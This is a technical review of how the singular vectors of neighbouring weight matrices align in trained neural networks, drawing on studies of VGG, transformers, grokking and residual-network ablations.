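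Noise left over from initialization can also hide alignment. Suppose a square trained matrix is the sum of a learned rank-one part of strength s and random noise whose largest singular value is about 2. If s is below 1, no outlier singular value appears, and the top singular vectors are almost unrelated to the learned directions. If s is above 1, an outlier appears at s + 1/s, and the squared cosine between its singular vector and the learned direction is 1 − 1/s². If two layers have learned the same direction with s = 1.5, the measured |⟨u₁, v₁⟩| is about 0.56. With s = 3 it is 0.89. Overlap may therefore rise during training partly because the learned part gets stronger relative to the noise, even if its directions stay the same.

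Finding the edge is harder in trained transformers. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) estimates the noise level from the median squared singular value, but describes the resulting threshold as only approximate because trained weights are not Gaussian and may have heavy-tailed spectra. *Diffract* (2026) also uses a rescaled Marchenko–Pastur edge, though it notes that trained spectra deviate significantly from the law. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) adds a margin for random fluctuations of the largest singular value. No sharp line separates learned directions from noise, which is another reason to report overlap for several values of k.

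In the three language models that Staats and colleagues examined, query matrices had larger outliers than attention-output matrices, which stayed closer to the random prediction. In a middle block of Pythia and of Llama, the output matrices had no significant outliers. Yet Jeong and colleagues found that the leading left singular vectors of these matrices, their main writing directions, had a mean absolute cosine of 0.89 between adjacent Llama layers, about 70 times chance. A matrix's spectrum can evidently look random overall even when many layers share its leading direction.

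The weakest directions can also contain learned structure. In the MLP matrices of Pythia, Staats and colleagues found singular values smaller than a random matrix would produce, and their singular vectors overlapped with directions in the layer's inputs. This overlap emerged late in pretraining. Removing small singular values after fine-tuning also significantly degraded performance. A top-k score ignores these directions, so it can miss this structure.

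## Small classifiers and pretrained VGG networks

Meller and Berkouk's 2023 study is still the main test of write-read overlap in trained image classifiers. They computed squared cosines between each layer's left singular vectors and the next layer's right singular vectors, first in small fully connected networks and then in VGG networks pretrained on ImageNet. In the small networks, a group of strong directions matched between layers. In the VGG networks, a single strong direction per layer stood out as a match, and batch normalization added a match between directions that carry almost no signal.

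### A block of matched directions

The first network classified MNIST handwritten digits. It had 784 inputs, three hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, 10 outputs and no biases. After five epochs (passes through the training data), it reached 94% test accuracy. Before training, the overlap between the singular directions of consecutive layers looked random. After training, the directions with the largest singular values overlapped strongly with each other, while the remaining directions overlapped more weakly and with no visible pattern. The table of squared cosines between the singular directions of the two 40 × 40 weight matrices split sharply into four blocks.

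Overlap between the top directions alone can produce all four blocks. For two square matrices, every row and column of the table sums to 1. Suppose the top 8 writing directions of one layer span the same subspace as the top 8 reading directions of the next. The two off-diagonal blocks are then zero, and the other 32 directions of each layer must span the same remaining 32 dimensions. Their average squared cosine is 1/32, slightly above the chance level of 1/40, even if they are completely random within that space.

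This pattern is weaker than the diagonal of large entries that the linear theory predicts, because a block requires only that the two subspaces match.

Meller and Berkouk then removed the weakly linked directions from the layers. Test accuracy changed by no more than its usual fluctuation of about 1%. They concluded that the network uses only a small fraction of its dimensions. That seems right, but the experiment is better evidence about rank than about overlap, because the removed directions also had the smallest singular values. Removing them changed each matrix only slightly, regardless of which directions the next layer used. A better test of overlap would remove strongly and weakly linked directions with equal singular values and compare the loss in accuracy.

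A second experiment gives better evidence that the block is real. It used networks with two hidden layers of n units each, trained on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing pictures. The "internal dimensions" of each table were estimated as the block size at which the sum of squared cosines most exceeds chance. Accuracy rose from 81% at n = 5 to about 87%, with no significant gain beyond n = 40. Averaged over 20 runs, the internal dimensions barely changed with n, apart from a slight upward trend in the first table. In a random table, the estimate fluctuates around half the available dimensions, so it would have grown in proportion to n.

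A balanced linear network would also show this independence from width. Its last matrix has ten rows and therefore rank at most ten, and balancedness imposes the same limit on every earlier layer, however wide the network is. The FashionMNIST results are consistent with this but don't confirm it, because an easy ten-class task may need only a few directions for other reasons.

Meller and Berkouk also found that the later layer's internal dimension was almost never larger than the earlier layer's, which they saw as a sign that the network gradually compresses its data. Only the first table really tests for compression, because the size of the last matrix partly guarantees the result in the second table. That matrix has only ten right singular vectors, so its internal dimension cannot exceed ten.

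### A chain of top directions in VGG

Meller and Berkouk analysed PyTorch's pretrained VGG networks with 11, 13, 16 and 19 weight layers, scoring each pair of directions by the effective filter that connects them. In all four networks, directions with high singular values seemed to form a chain across several consecutive deep layers. They named this chain the "super-feature". Such a chain can form because each layer maps its top reading direction to its top writing direction, and the next layer reads most strongly from that direction.

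To find out what the chain responds to, they ran images through VGG-16 and projected each layer's activations onto its top reading direction, which gives one greyscale image per layer. For the two photographs they show, the images from layers 5 to 10 highlight the outline of the main object. They then compared the projections with the output of the Sobel filter, a standard edge detector, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one per class. In each of layers 6 to 10, the top direction had a higher average cosine similarity to the filter's output than any of the other top 100 directions.

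The similarity of the top direction would mean little without the other 99 for comparison. They took absolute values of the projections, and the Sobel output is never negative, so even unrelated images would have a high similarity. For two images made of the absolute values of independent Gaussian noise, it would be 2/π, or about 0.64.

The chain is probably a real dependency between neighbouring layers, but it could have causes other than balancedness. Gradient descent tends to add weight along a layer's average input, which is usually far from zero after a ReLU. Suppose one layer's output before the ReLU lies mostly along a direction u, and the next layer's top input direction is the positive part of u, which is what remains after the ReLU. If half of u's squared length is in positive coordinates, the squared cosine between the two directions is 0.5. In a layer with 512 channels, that is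 256 times the chance level.

This explanation would also fit the resemblance to an edge detector. Projecting onto the average activation roughly measures how active the whole layer is at each image position, and activity may well be highest along outlines. Remeasuring the overlap after removing the average activation from both directions would show how much of the chain remains.

Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023), in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, found that the principal components of a layer's input activations in image classifiers approximate the leading right singular subspaces of its weights. This supports the idea that layers read along their inputs' main directions. They also found that when two networks are trained from different random starting weights, their activations differ approximately by a rotation, and the next layer's weights differ by the same rotation. Neighbouring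 layers are therefore closely coordinated through the activations that pass between them.

This coordination reduces to write-read overlap only in the special case where the first layer, W₁, has uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and no activation function. The covariance of its outputs is then proportional to W₁W₁ᵀ, whose eigenvectors are the left singular vectors of W₁, so a next layer that reads along its inputs' principal components reads the directions W₁ writes most strongly. Correlated inputs and ReLU both change the covariance, so a layer can align closely with its inputs' principal components and still have a modest overlap with the previous layer's weights.

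### Matched directions that carry no signal

In VGG networks trained with batch normalization and weight decay, Meller and Berkouk repeatedly found strong links between the directions with the smallest singular values in consecutive layers. The pattern was clearest with the mixed flattening, which gives both layers' singular vectors one entry per shared channel. For layers 2 and 3 of VGG-19 with batch normalization, the table of absolute cosines had three blocks along its diagonal. The first block contained the directions with substantial singular values, and the other two contained directions whose singular values were negligible by comparison but measurably above zero.

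These matches say nothing about signal flow. Without an activation in between, the signal that passes from the j-th direction of W₁ to the k-th direction of W₂ is scaled by

σⱼ(W₁) · σₖ(W₂) · ⟨vₖ, uⱼ⟩.

An SVD returns vectors of unit length however small their singular values are, so a score based on the vectors alone gives full weight to a match between near-null directions. For example, two directions with singular values of 0.001 and a cosine of 1 have a squared-cosine score of 1, although they contribute a factor of only 0.000001. Two directions with singular values of 5 and a cosine of 0.1 contribute a factor of 2.5, but their score is 0.01.

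Inactive channels are the simplest explanation. If a channel's incoming and outgoing weights are all close to zero, the earlier layer hardly writes to that channel and the later layer hardly reads from it. If 20 of 64 channels are inactive and all other directions are stronger, the 20 weakest left singular vectors of the earlier matrix and the 20 weakest right singular vectors of the later one span the same 20 coordinate axes. Their subspace overlap is 1, compared with 0.31 by chance.

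Inactive channels also confine the strong directions to the 44 remaining channels, so the expected squared cosine between two random strong directions rises from 1/64 to 1/44. For a network with many inactive channels, the chance level should therefore be calculated from the number of active channels.

The singular vectors of VGG-19 fit this explanation. Each channel of the second layer belonged clearly to one of the three blocks. Meller and Berkouk concluded that all channels in the two weak blocks could be pruned without changing the network's behaviour, and they could identify these channels without running any images. They reasoned that negligible singular values reduce the channels' output to zero, but this is incomplete because the batch normalization after the convolution can scale a tiny output back up. Pruning is safe if the learned gain is also near zero or if the next layer's weights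 on the channel are negligible. The match with the next layer's near-null directions suggests the second condition holds.

#### How channels become inactive

Mehta, Kim and Theobalt (2018), in *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks*, had already found such channels from activations and learned gains. They trained a CNN with seven convolutional layers, batch normalization and ReLU on CIFAR-10. With the Adam optimizer and a moderate penalty on squared weights, about 70% of the filters no longer responded to any training image, and the test error was 10.5%. Setting these inactive filters to zero did not change the test error. Without the penalty, almost all filters stayed active.

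Their explanation is that a filter that responds to only a few images rarely receives a gradient from the loss, while the penalty shrinks it at every step. Once the filter stops responding altogether, its incoming weights, gain and outgoing weights receive no gradient from the loss, so the penalty shrinks them all towards zero. Neighbouring layers end up with matching near-null directions because they share an unused channel, which does not require any strong directions to align.

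Meller and Berkouk noted an apparent conflict with these results. Mehta and colleagues saw inactive filters under plain SGD only when the penalty was strong enough to hurt accuracy, but PyTorch's default training script for VGG-19 uses SGD. The conflict is smaller than it looks because the inactive filters under SGD were concentrated in the first layers, and the VGG-19 table also comes from early layers. In one CIFAR-100 network, Mehta and colleagues found that 64% of the first layer's filters were inactive, compared with 4% of all filters. However, SGD with weaker penalties left no inactive filters in their CIFAR networks, so some of the difference remains unexplained.

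The number of inactive channels also depends on the dataset. With Adam and the same penalty, Mehta and colleagues could prune 86% of the filters in a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, but only 7% (292 of 4,224) in one trained on ImageNet. Matched near-null directions are therefore a bigger concern for large networks trained on small datasets.

Noise in SGD may also contribute. If a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights are all zero, they stay zero under SGD, provided its activation function maps zero to zero. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) shows that gradient noise can pull a neuron towards this state even where the average gradient would push it away. The noise is stronger at higher learning rates and smaller batch sizes.

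They describe a similar trap for two neurons with identical incoming weights and identical outgoing weights. The difference between the two neurons' coordinate axes is a null direction for both layers, although both neurons are active. Deleting both neurons would damage the network, but merging them into one neuron with doubled outgoing weights would not. In VGG-19, the near-null directions lay on separate groups of channels, which fits inactive channels better than duplicates.

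The problem probably extends beyond VGG-19. *CNN Filter DB*, a 2022 survey of trained convolutional filters, reports that publicly available CNNs often contain degenerate layers and links sparse filters to overparameterization. A study of overlap in pretrained CNNs should first check for inactive channels.

### Later work on pretrained vision models

Meller and Berkouk tested only networks without skip connections, so their results don't extend to ResNets or vision transformers. They present the VGG results mostly as graphs and heat maps, without average overlaps per layer, so it is hard to judge how far the chain's overlaps exceed chance. Their score also doesn't account for the ReLU between layers. They left a detailed analysis for future work but published code that loads the pretrained VGG-16, so others could compute the missing numbers.

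Most of the more recent work addresses other questions, but *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) tracks overlap during training and reports a weak match in the top ranks that later fades.

Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, compared the weights of separately trained VGG-type networks, after rotating their activations into a common basis. They found similar learned directions across different sets of natural images, well beyond the first few layers. Their similarity score takes singular values into account. For two weight covariance matrices C₁ and C₂, it is

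‖C₁^(1/2) C₂^(1/2)‖_* / √(tr C₁ · tr C₂),

where ‖·‖_* is the sum of the singular values and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. They first shrink the eigenvalues to reduce noise, and set the zero point of the score to the similarity between a matrix and a random rotation of itself.

The same formula would work for consecutive layers. With C₁ = W₁W₁ᵀ and C₂ = W₂ᵀW₂, it becomes ‖W₂W₁‖_* / (‖W₁‖_F ‖W₂‖_F). This equals 1 only if the two matrices are balanced up to an overall scale, and near-null directions contribute almost nothing. For the matched pair in the linear theory, whose product has singular values 25 and 4, the score is 29/29 = 1. For the turned pair, whose product has singular values 10 and 10, it is 20/29, or about 0.69. The turned pair scores this high even though its layers' top directions are perpendicular, so the random-rotation baseline is necessary.

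The closest result in vision transformers comes from *SINDER* (Wang, Zhang and Salzmann, 2024), which studied an artefact in DINOv2-giant, a pretrained 40-layer model that represents an image as a set of vectors, one per patch. A few of these vectors are far longer than the rest, averaging 434 in length compared with 58 in the last layer, and they point in almost the same direction in every image. Wang and colleagues approximated each block, including its skip connection, by a single matrix. From about layer 20 on, the leading left singular vector of the product of all matrices up to each layer closely matched the direction of the long vectors.

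The top left singular vectors of the individual attention blocks were also within 40 degrees of this direction after layer 19. This resembles the chain in VGG, but it does not measure write-read overlap. Two vectors within 40 degrees of the same direction can still be 80 degrees apart. The skip connection also passes every direction through unchanged, so neighbouring blocks could share strong directions even if their weights were unrelated.

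Wang and colleagues then repaired the model by fine-tuning only the singular values of its linear layers, with all singular vectors frozen. They continued until at least three quarters of recent images had fewer than three of the long vectors in every layer. The repair could therefore change the order of the entries in any table of cosines between the model's weight matrices, but not their values.

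## Overlap during training in four architectures

Meller and Berkouk looked mostly at finished networks, so their results don't show when overlap arises or whether it lasts. In 2024, Yunis and colleagues tracked overlap through training in four kinds of network, and Yunis revised and extended the study in a 2026 thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*. They found that a weak overlap between the strongest directions of neighbouring layers appeared early in training and then faded. The weight matrices still became concentrated in fewer directions, which in the linear theory happens because neighbouring layers are aligned.

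### The four networks

| Network | Task | Optimizer and learning rate | Pair followed in detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | classifying CIFAR-10 images | SGD with momentum, 0.1 | 11th and 12th convolutions |
| UNet | generating MNIST digits | AdamW, 0.0003 | 3rd and 4th convolutions |
| LSTM | recognizing speech from LibriSpeech | AdamW, 0.0003 | input matrices of the 3rd and 4th layers |
| Transformer | modelling text from WikiText-103 | AdamW, 0.0006 | W_in and W_out of the 8th MLP block |

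The UNet, a CNN that shrinks an image and then enlarges it, learns to generate digits by removing noise. The LSTM processes each recording in both directions. The transformer has a 768-dimensional residual stream and 12 layers, each with 12 heads of 64 dimensions. Yunis and colleagues took most settings from earlier work, so the training is fairly typical of small models. They trained every network with three random seeds and averaged the results.

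They plotted the diagonal cosines for the pairs in the last column, and the ten-rank mean for all consecutive pairs.

### An early overlap that fades

None of the networks started out balanced, as expected, because the usual initialization draws each layer's weights independently. Shortly after training began, a little overlap appeared in the top ranks of the plotted pairs, then became more diffuse as training continued. The ten-rank mean had no clear trend across the architectures. In the LSTM it rose slightly around the first epoch, when the early overlap formed, and in the transformer it varied in bands with depth.

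Yunis and colleagues contrast these changes with alignment in linear networks, which they describe as static. But gradient flow in a linear network conserves W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂, not the overlap itself. If training starts from unbalanced weights, the overlap of the top directions should rise as the learned weights outgrow this fixed difference. The early rise therefore fits the linear theory, but the later decline is harder to reconcile with it.

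Part of the decline could be an artifact of the score, because diagonal cosines fall when strong directions mix or swap ranks within a shared subspace. Yunis's thesis tests this with one plot, which shows the full table of cosines between two layers of an MLP trained on CIFAR-10. Most of the signal was on the diagonal, but the plot covers only one pair of layers in a simpler network. Computing the subspace overlap for the four main networks would show whether the layers' subspaces also become less aligned.

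Another measurement limits when the overlap can decline. Yunis and colleagues compared each matrix's singular vectors during training with its final ones, and found that the top vectors settle earlier than the weak ones. Once the top vectors of two neighbouring layers stop changing, the overlap between them can't change either. So the overlap declines either while these vectors are still changing or mainly in ranks that settle later.

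#### Falling rank without alignment

Yunis and colleagues measured concentration by effective rank, which they define as the entropy of the singular values normalized to sum to 1. Effective rank fell during training in nearly all matrices of all four networks.

To compare layers, they divide this entropy by the number of singular values, R. With the formula as printed, R equal singular values give ln(R)/R, which is 0.065 for R = 64 but 0.012 for R = 512. This makes it hard to compare layers of different widths, but it doesn't affect a fall over time within one matrix. The more common definition of effective rank is the exponential of the entropy, which equals R when all R singular values are equal.

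They also removed the smaller half of the singular values from every matrix except the last, at many points in training. The loss stayed close to that of the full network in all four architectures, so the remaining half accounts for most of the network's performance. But that half can contain hundreds of directions, and the overlap score covers only ten, so the pruning result is compatible with either high or low overlap.

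In a balanced linear network, a strong direction grows faster because the neighbouring layers amplify the same direction. The singular values of the practical networks concentrated without much overlap between layers, so Yunis concludes that a different mechanism is responsible. That seems right, and the mechanism may not require the layers to align at all. If one of 100 equal singular values grows tenfold, the effective rank (exponential form) falls from 100 to about 88, whatever directions the neighbouring layers use.

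#### Two versions of one abstract

An early version of the study appeared at a 2024 workshop, and its abstract exists in two forms with conflicting claims about the overlap. In *Rank Minimization, Alignment and Weight Decay in Neural Networks*, Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2024) wrote that large singular values grow much faster "despite weak alignment" between neighbouring layers. In the form on the conference's website, they wrote that this growth "correlates with increased alignment" of the top singular vectors.

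The later texts support the first version. In the full paper, Yunis and colleagues report only a weak signal, and in the thesis Yunis adds that it later disappears. The second version may refer to the brief early rise, but it suggests that overlap keeps increasing as rank falls. Both versions also state that weight decay promotes alignment, which the full results support strongly only for the transformer.

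#### Larger language models

The thesis adds measurements from four Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, which have public checkpoints from throughout training. In the seventh layer's MLP, overlap was again mostly absent except in the top rank, and it appeared much later in the largest model. The plots were also less noisy for larger models, which Yunis suggests is because random vectors are closer to perpendicular in higher dimensions. The chance level falls by a factor of about 1.8 from the smallest model's width of 768 to the largest model's 2,560.

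The ten-rank mean was higher in all layers of the larger model, and Yunis thinks the cleaner signal may be why. Lower noise would reduce the mean of absolute cosines, so chance can't account for this increase. If the plots use the same colour scale, the larger model probably has more real overlap in its leading directions. One of the pairs is doubtful, however, because in Pythia W_O doesn't feed W_in of the same block.

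### Connections outside the score

Yunis and colleagues ignored skip connections, so their transformer results leave out most of the pairs of layers that could communicate. The omission also matters for the UNet, because the standard design copies early feature maps directly to late layers. A late layer could therefore match an early one closely without raising any of the plotted scores.

Skip connections can't fully explain the weak overlap, because VGG-16 has none and its overlap also faded. VGG-16 has ReLU and batch normalization between its convolutions, and either could prevent the match that the linear theory predicts.

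For convolutions, Yunis and colleagues used only the centre position of the later filter. This choice is easier to defend for the VGG pair they plotted than for most others. By the 11th convolution of a standard VGG-16, pooling has reduced a 32 × 32 image to 2 × 2 positions. As a 3 × 3 filter moves over these four positions, its centre weight always falls on the image, while a side weight does so at two positions and a corner weight at one. The centre weight therefore accounts for a quarter of the times any weight is applied to the image, compared with about a ninth on a large image.

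This may also help explain why they found poorer overlap at the edges of filters, because edge weights in these layers receive less signal to learn from. Leaving out eight of the nine positions loses more in earlier layers, where the images are larger. Meller and Berkouk's effective-filter score, which includes every position, would show how much the choice matters.

Yunis suspects that larger networks do align, but that the alignment may be visible only after the activation and for particular inputs. Weight matrices alone can't confirm this, because they don't show which units are active.

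### Query and key matrices

Yunis and colleagues attribute the bands in the transformer's scores to the query-key pairs and point out that no nonlinearity separates the two matrices. There is good reason to expect real overlap in these pairs. This transformer adds position information to its inputs instead of rotating queries and keys, so gradient flow would conserve the full query-key imbalance. AdamW doesn't follow that law exactly, but Kobayashi and colleagues found that the query-key product had significantly lower rank with weight decay, as it should in a balanced pair.

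However, chance would also produce bands. The chance level of overlap is 0.10 in the 64-dimensional attention heads and 0.029 for all other pairs, which are compared in 768 dimensions because this model's MLP hidden layer is also 768 wide. Before any training, overlap would therefore be about 3.5 times as high in the attention-head rows as in the others.

Averaging would make these chance bands look more regular without removing them. Each query-key score is a mean over ten ranks, 12 heads and three seeds, which would reduce its random variation to about 0.004. The scores outside the heads average over fewer numbers, but each number varies less, so their random variation is also about 0.004. The gap of 0.07 between the two levels would therefore be visible at every depth. The size of the heads is enough to explain a query-key band up to 3.5 times as high as its surroundings.

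The value-output pairs are a useful comparison because they also meet in 64 dimensions and so have the same chance level as the query-key pairs. If only the query-key rows stand out, their scores must be clearly above 0.10. Yunis and colleagues mention only queries and keys when they describe the bands, which is some evidence that training contributes. But it would be puzzling if only the query-key pairs stood out, because W_V and W_O also have no nonlinearity between them, and the linear theory predicts overlap for both pairs.

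Neither version of the study reports a random baseline for the overlap or numerical scores for the bands. The start of training can serve as a baseline, since the initial matrices are independent random draws. A band is due to chance if it is there from the first step and stays equally high, and learned if it rises during training. Yunis and colleagues released their code, so others could compute the missing numbers.

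### Weight decay and initial weights

Weight decay should help layers align because it removes the imbalance left over from initialization. Yunis and colleagues trained each network with seven decay strengths between 0 and 10. They plotted the results for strengths of 0, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 for VGG, and 0, 0.1, 1 and 10 for the other three networks.

Stronger weight decay lowered the effective rank in all four architectures, and eventually shrank all the weights towards zero. VGG collapsed this way at a smaller decay coefficient, perhaps because it was trained with SGD instead of AdamW. The highest overlap within each network also tended to increase with decay. But only the transformer developed a close match between the top directions of consecutive layers, and the thesis reports this only for the strongest decay. At that setting, even the two matrices of an MLP block overlapped strongly,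 despite the activation between them.

The rate at which weight decay removes imbalance offers a partial explanation. If the linear law applied to AdamW, the half-life of the imbalance at the transformer's highest learning rate would be about 5,800 steps for an ordinary decay of 0.1 and 58 steps for a decay of 10. WikiText-103 contains about 100 million words, so one pass through the data would take around 200 steps if each batch held 256 sequences of 2,048 tokens. Much of the initial imbalance could therefore last for many passes with a decay of 0.1, whereas a decay of 10 would remove most of it within the first pass.

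In the other networks, removing the initial imbalance was not enough to align the layers. For the UNet and the LSTM, the same calculation gives the imbalance a half-life of about 116 steps at a decay of 10, but their layers didn't align tightly. In VGG, momentum multiplies the effective learning rate by ten, so even the ordinary decay of 0.0001 would remove more than 99% of the initial imbalance over the 164 epochs of training. The overlap in VGG still faded.

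Strong decay could also raise the overlap by switching off hidden units. If only 10 of the 768 hidden units in an MLP block kept substantial weights, the strong directions of both matrices would lie almost entirely within those ten coordinates, where two random directions have a mean absolute cosine of 0.26. The matrices would then look aligned even if they used those ten units in unrelated ways. Flipping the signs of randomly chosen rows of W_in would show how much of the overlap comes from shared units.

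#### Smaller initial weights

Changing the scale of the initial weights tests the role of imbalance more directly. For the thesis, Yunis trained MLPs on CIFAR-10 with PyTorch's default initial weights multiplied by factors from 0.001 to 1. The imbalance grows with the square of this factor, so multiplying the weights by 0.1 makes it 100 times smaller. In a linear network, the facing singular vectors of neighbouring layers should then match much better.

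The overlap was only slightly stronger with smaller initial weights. Yunis regards this as agreement with the linear theory, which does predict the direction of the effect. But the small size of the effect suggests that leftover imbalance was not the main obstacle to alignment, since making it a hundred or ten thousand times smaller should then have helped a lot. The activations probably matter more in this network, because they allow the off-diagonal part of the imbalance to grow again during training.

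In a similar experiment, Yunis compared learning rates of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, because a 2025 result for deep linear networks suggests that sufficiently large steps can bring layers into balance. According to the figure caption in the thesis, overlap increases with the learning rate, but according to the main text, it was strongest at 0.01. These accounts conflict, so the experiment can't support a conclusion about large steps until someone checks the underlying scores.

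### True and random labels

Neural networks can memorize training images with random labels without learning anything that helps with new images. Yunis and colleagues used this to test whether overlap depends on what a network learns. They trained a four-layer MLP on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs, once with the true labels and once with completely random ones. Both runs used SGD with momentum, a constant learning rate of 0.001, and no weight decay.

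Both networks reached zero training error. In the network trained on true labels, the middle layers had a low effective rank and their top directions stayed aligned until the end of training. In the network trained on random labels, the layers had a much higher effective rank, and the overlap formed early but then disappeared. The true-label network is the study's clearest case of lasting overlap across activations, and it shows that such overlap doesn't require strong weight decay.

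The early overlap with random labels could come from the images, which still have the same average and the same strong directions of variation. These affect the first updates under any labelling. The overlap can't come from the classes, because the labels are unrelated to the images. As training continues, the network has to separate thousands of individual images, and the directions needed for this may replace the early ones.

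Yunis suggests that a network trained on true labels may need alignment to pass signals from input to output. However, the network trained on random labels passed enough signal to fit every training image without lasting overlap in the top ranks. Alignment is therefore not necessary for fitting the data, though it can accompany a solution that generalizes.

The higher rank may also explain some of the lost overlap. A network that memorizes needs many directions of similar strength, and these easily mix or swap order, which lowers the diagonal cosines. Computing subspace overlap at several values of k for both networks could help separate the two explanations.

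The thesis repeats the comparison on VGG-16 and the LSTM. The results were similar but weaker, and the LSTM was too small to memorize all the random labels. With true labels, overlap in the middle layers of both networks persisted throughout training. This seems to conflict with the main experiments, where overlap faded in the same two architectures when they were trained on true labels.

For the label experiment, Yunis trained VGG at a constant learning rate of 0.01 without weight decay, while the main run started at 0.1, lowered the rate three times and used a small amount of weight decay. The LSTM trained for 200 epochs instead of 50. The plotted layers may also differ. Yunis doesn't discuss the discrepancy in overlap, but it suggests that whether overlap lasts depends on the training settings or the choice of layers as well as the architecture. These results don't show that overlap always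 fades in practical networks.

### Delayed generalization

Some small networks fit their training data quickly but perform well on new data only after much longer training, which is called grokking. Yunis and colleagues studied grokking in a one-layer transformer that learns modular addition, in which sums wrap around like hours on a clock. They compared the output directions of the embedding, the matrix that turns each input number into a vector, with the input directions of the first attention matrix. No activation separates these two matrices, although a skip connection also carries the embedding's output to later layers.

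| Share of data used for training | Weight decay | Generalization | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | none | absent throughout the run | no low-rank solution |
| 30% | 1.0 | sudden, after a long delay | falls as the network generalizes |
| 70% | none | gradual | becomes low |
| 90% | none | present | low from the beginning of training |

The three networks that generalized had more overlap in their top ranks than the one that didn't. In the run with delayed generalization, the overlap began early at middle ranks and moved towards the top ranks as training continued. The mean over the top ten ranks would not show this early overlap, because the matched directions had not yet entered the top ten.

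This movement is consistent with learned directions starting out weaker than the random ones and gradually overtaking them. It is also some evidence of balance. A pair of matching vectors stays on the diagonal only if its singular values hold the same position, in order of size, in both matrices, so a pair that moves up the diagonal must be overtaking the others at about the same pace in both. Balancedness would produce this, since it forces the two matrices to have equal singular values, but weight decay could too, by removing the same unused directions from both.

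The comparison doesn't show that overlap causes generalization, or the reverse. The same runs also had lower rank, and they differed in the amount of data, the weight decay or both. The 70% run used different optimizer settings as well. To isolate overlap, an experiment would have to change it while keeping the rank and the training data the same, for example by adding a penalty on misaligned top directions.

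Results from a deeper network weaken the link further. Yunis trained a 12-layer ReLU network, 400 units wide, on 2,000 MNIST digits. He made the initial weights eight times their usual size to delay generalization and set the weight decay to 0.01. The weight matrices again became low-rank when the network started to generalize, but the overlap between its first two layers did not move up the diagonal.

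In both networks, rank therefore fell alongside delayed generalization, but overlap rose only in the modular-addition transformer. In the abstract of a companion workshop paper, *Grokking, Rank Minimization and Generalization in Deep Learning* (2024), Yunis and colleagues also link generalization to low rank and do not mention overlap between layers. The difference in overlap is at least consistent with the linear theory, because the transformer's two matrices have no activation between them, whereas the digit classifier's matrices do.

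## Removing residual connections, activations and normalization one at a time

The four networks that Yunis and colleagues followed differ in architecture, task and optimizer, so comparing them can't show which component weakens the overlap. Jeong and colleagues removed one component at a time from a small image classifier. Their main score is same-side continuity, the absolute cosine between the top right singular vectors of adjacent layers, or between their top left ones. This differs from the write-read overlap of the linear theory, but a revised version of the paper reports both for the same networks, so the two can be compared directly.

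### Sixteen layers trained on digits

The classifier maps an MNIST image to a 256-dimensional vector and passes it through 16 layers of equal width before a final layer predicts the digit. With skip connections, each of the 16 layers turns its input h into h + ReLU(Wh). The layers have no biases. Jeong and colleagues trained each variant for 20 epochs with Adam and averaged the results over three seeds. Chance level is 0.05 in all three overlap columns.

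| Skip connections | Activation | LayerNorm | Test accuracy | Continuity, right vectors | Continuity, left vectors | Write-read overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | ReLU | no | 97.6% | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| yes | none | no | 90.9% | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| no | ReLU | no | 72.7% | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| no | none | no | 70.6% | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| yes | none | yes | 92.4% | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
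| yes | ReLU | yes | 97.9% | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.30 |

Skip connections and ReLU each produce modest right-side continuity alone, and together they raise it to 0.96. The first version of the paper gave 0.22, 0.38 and 0.05 for the second, third and fourth networks. The ranking held on six image datasets, where networks with both components stayed above 0.92 and those with skip connections but no activation stayed below 0.27. Depth matters less, since a residual ReLU network with only four layers reached 0.82.

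Better accuracy doesn't explain the difference. A residual network with tanh and one with a LeakyReLU that multiplies negative inputs by 0.7, instead of setting them to zero, both reached about 97% accuracy. Right-side continuity was 0.85 with tanh and 0.19 with LeakyReLU.

The absolute values are less reliable than the ranking of conditions. Continuity in the residual network without activations ranged from 0.04 to 0.64 when Jeong and colleagues changed the width and training schedule, and they recommend using the scores only to compare conditions. Continuity is also high only for the top singular direction. In an earlier set of runs, the second right singular vectors of adjacent residual ReLU layers had a mean cosine of only 0.20, and the second left singular vectors were at chance.

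#### Continuity and write-read overlap in the same networks

The fourth row of the table is a plain stack of linear layers, the setting of the linear theory. Its same-side continuity is at chance, but its write-read overlap is six times chance, which is the pattern expected from balancedness. An overlap near 1 would be surprising because these networks started from ordinary random weights and trained with Adam.

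Adding ReLU to the plain network raised write-read overlap from 0.31 to 0.59, so an activation doesn't necessarily destroy the overlap. But the increase may have little to do with balance. ReLU gives the layers a large average input, which could also raise the overlap, as it may in VGG's chain of top directions. The plain ReLU network also trained poorly, and failed to train at all when Jeong and colleagues switched to SGD.

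A network can have high continuity on both sides without high write-read overlap. The residual network with ReLU and LayerNorm has continuity of around 0.9 on both sides but a write-read overlap of only 0.30.

### Why skip connections make gradients similar

The proposed mechanism starts with the gradients. For a residual layer with weights W_l, the gradient of the loss is

G_l = E[D_l g_{l+1} h_lᵀ],

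where h_l is the layer's input, g_{l+1} is the gradient with respect to the residual stream just after the layer, and D_l is a diagonal matrix with the slope of each neuron's activation. Because of the skip connection, h_{l+1} equals h_l plus the output of a single layer, and g_l equals g_{l+1} plus a single layer's contribution. If those contributions are small, neighbouring layers receive nearly the same inputs and nearly the same error signals. Training then adds weight along similar input directions in both. Without skip connections, each layer's input has passed through another random matrix, and the resemblance disappears.

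The measurements support this step. At the first backward pass, before any weight had changed, the top right singular vectors of adjacent gradients already had a mean cosine of 0.95. For the weights, the mean cosine was 0.04 at that point and rose to 0.96 during training. In networks without skip connections, gradient continuity was at chance level. The weights also followed the long-run average of the gradients more closely than they followed any single gradient. Their top right singular vector had a cosine of 0.42 with that of the current gradient and 0.84 with that of an average over roughly the last thousand steps.

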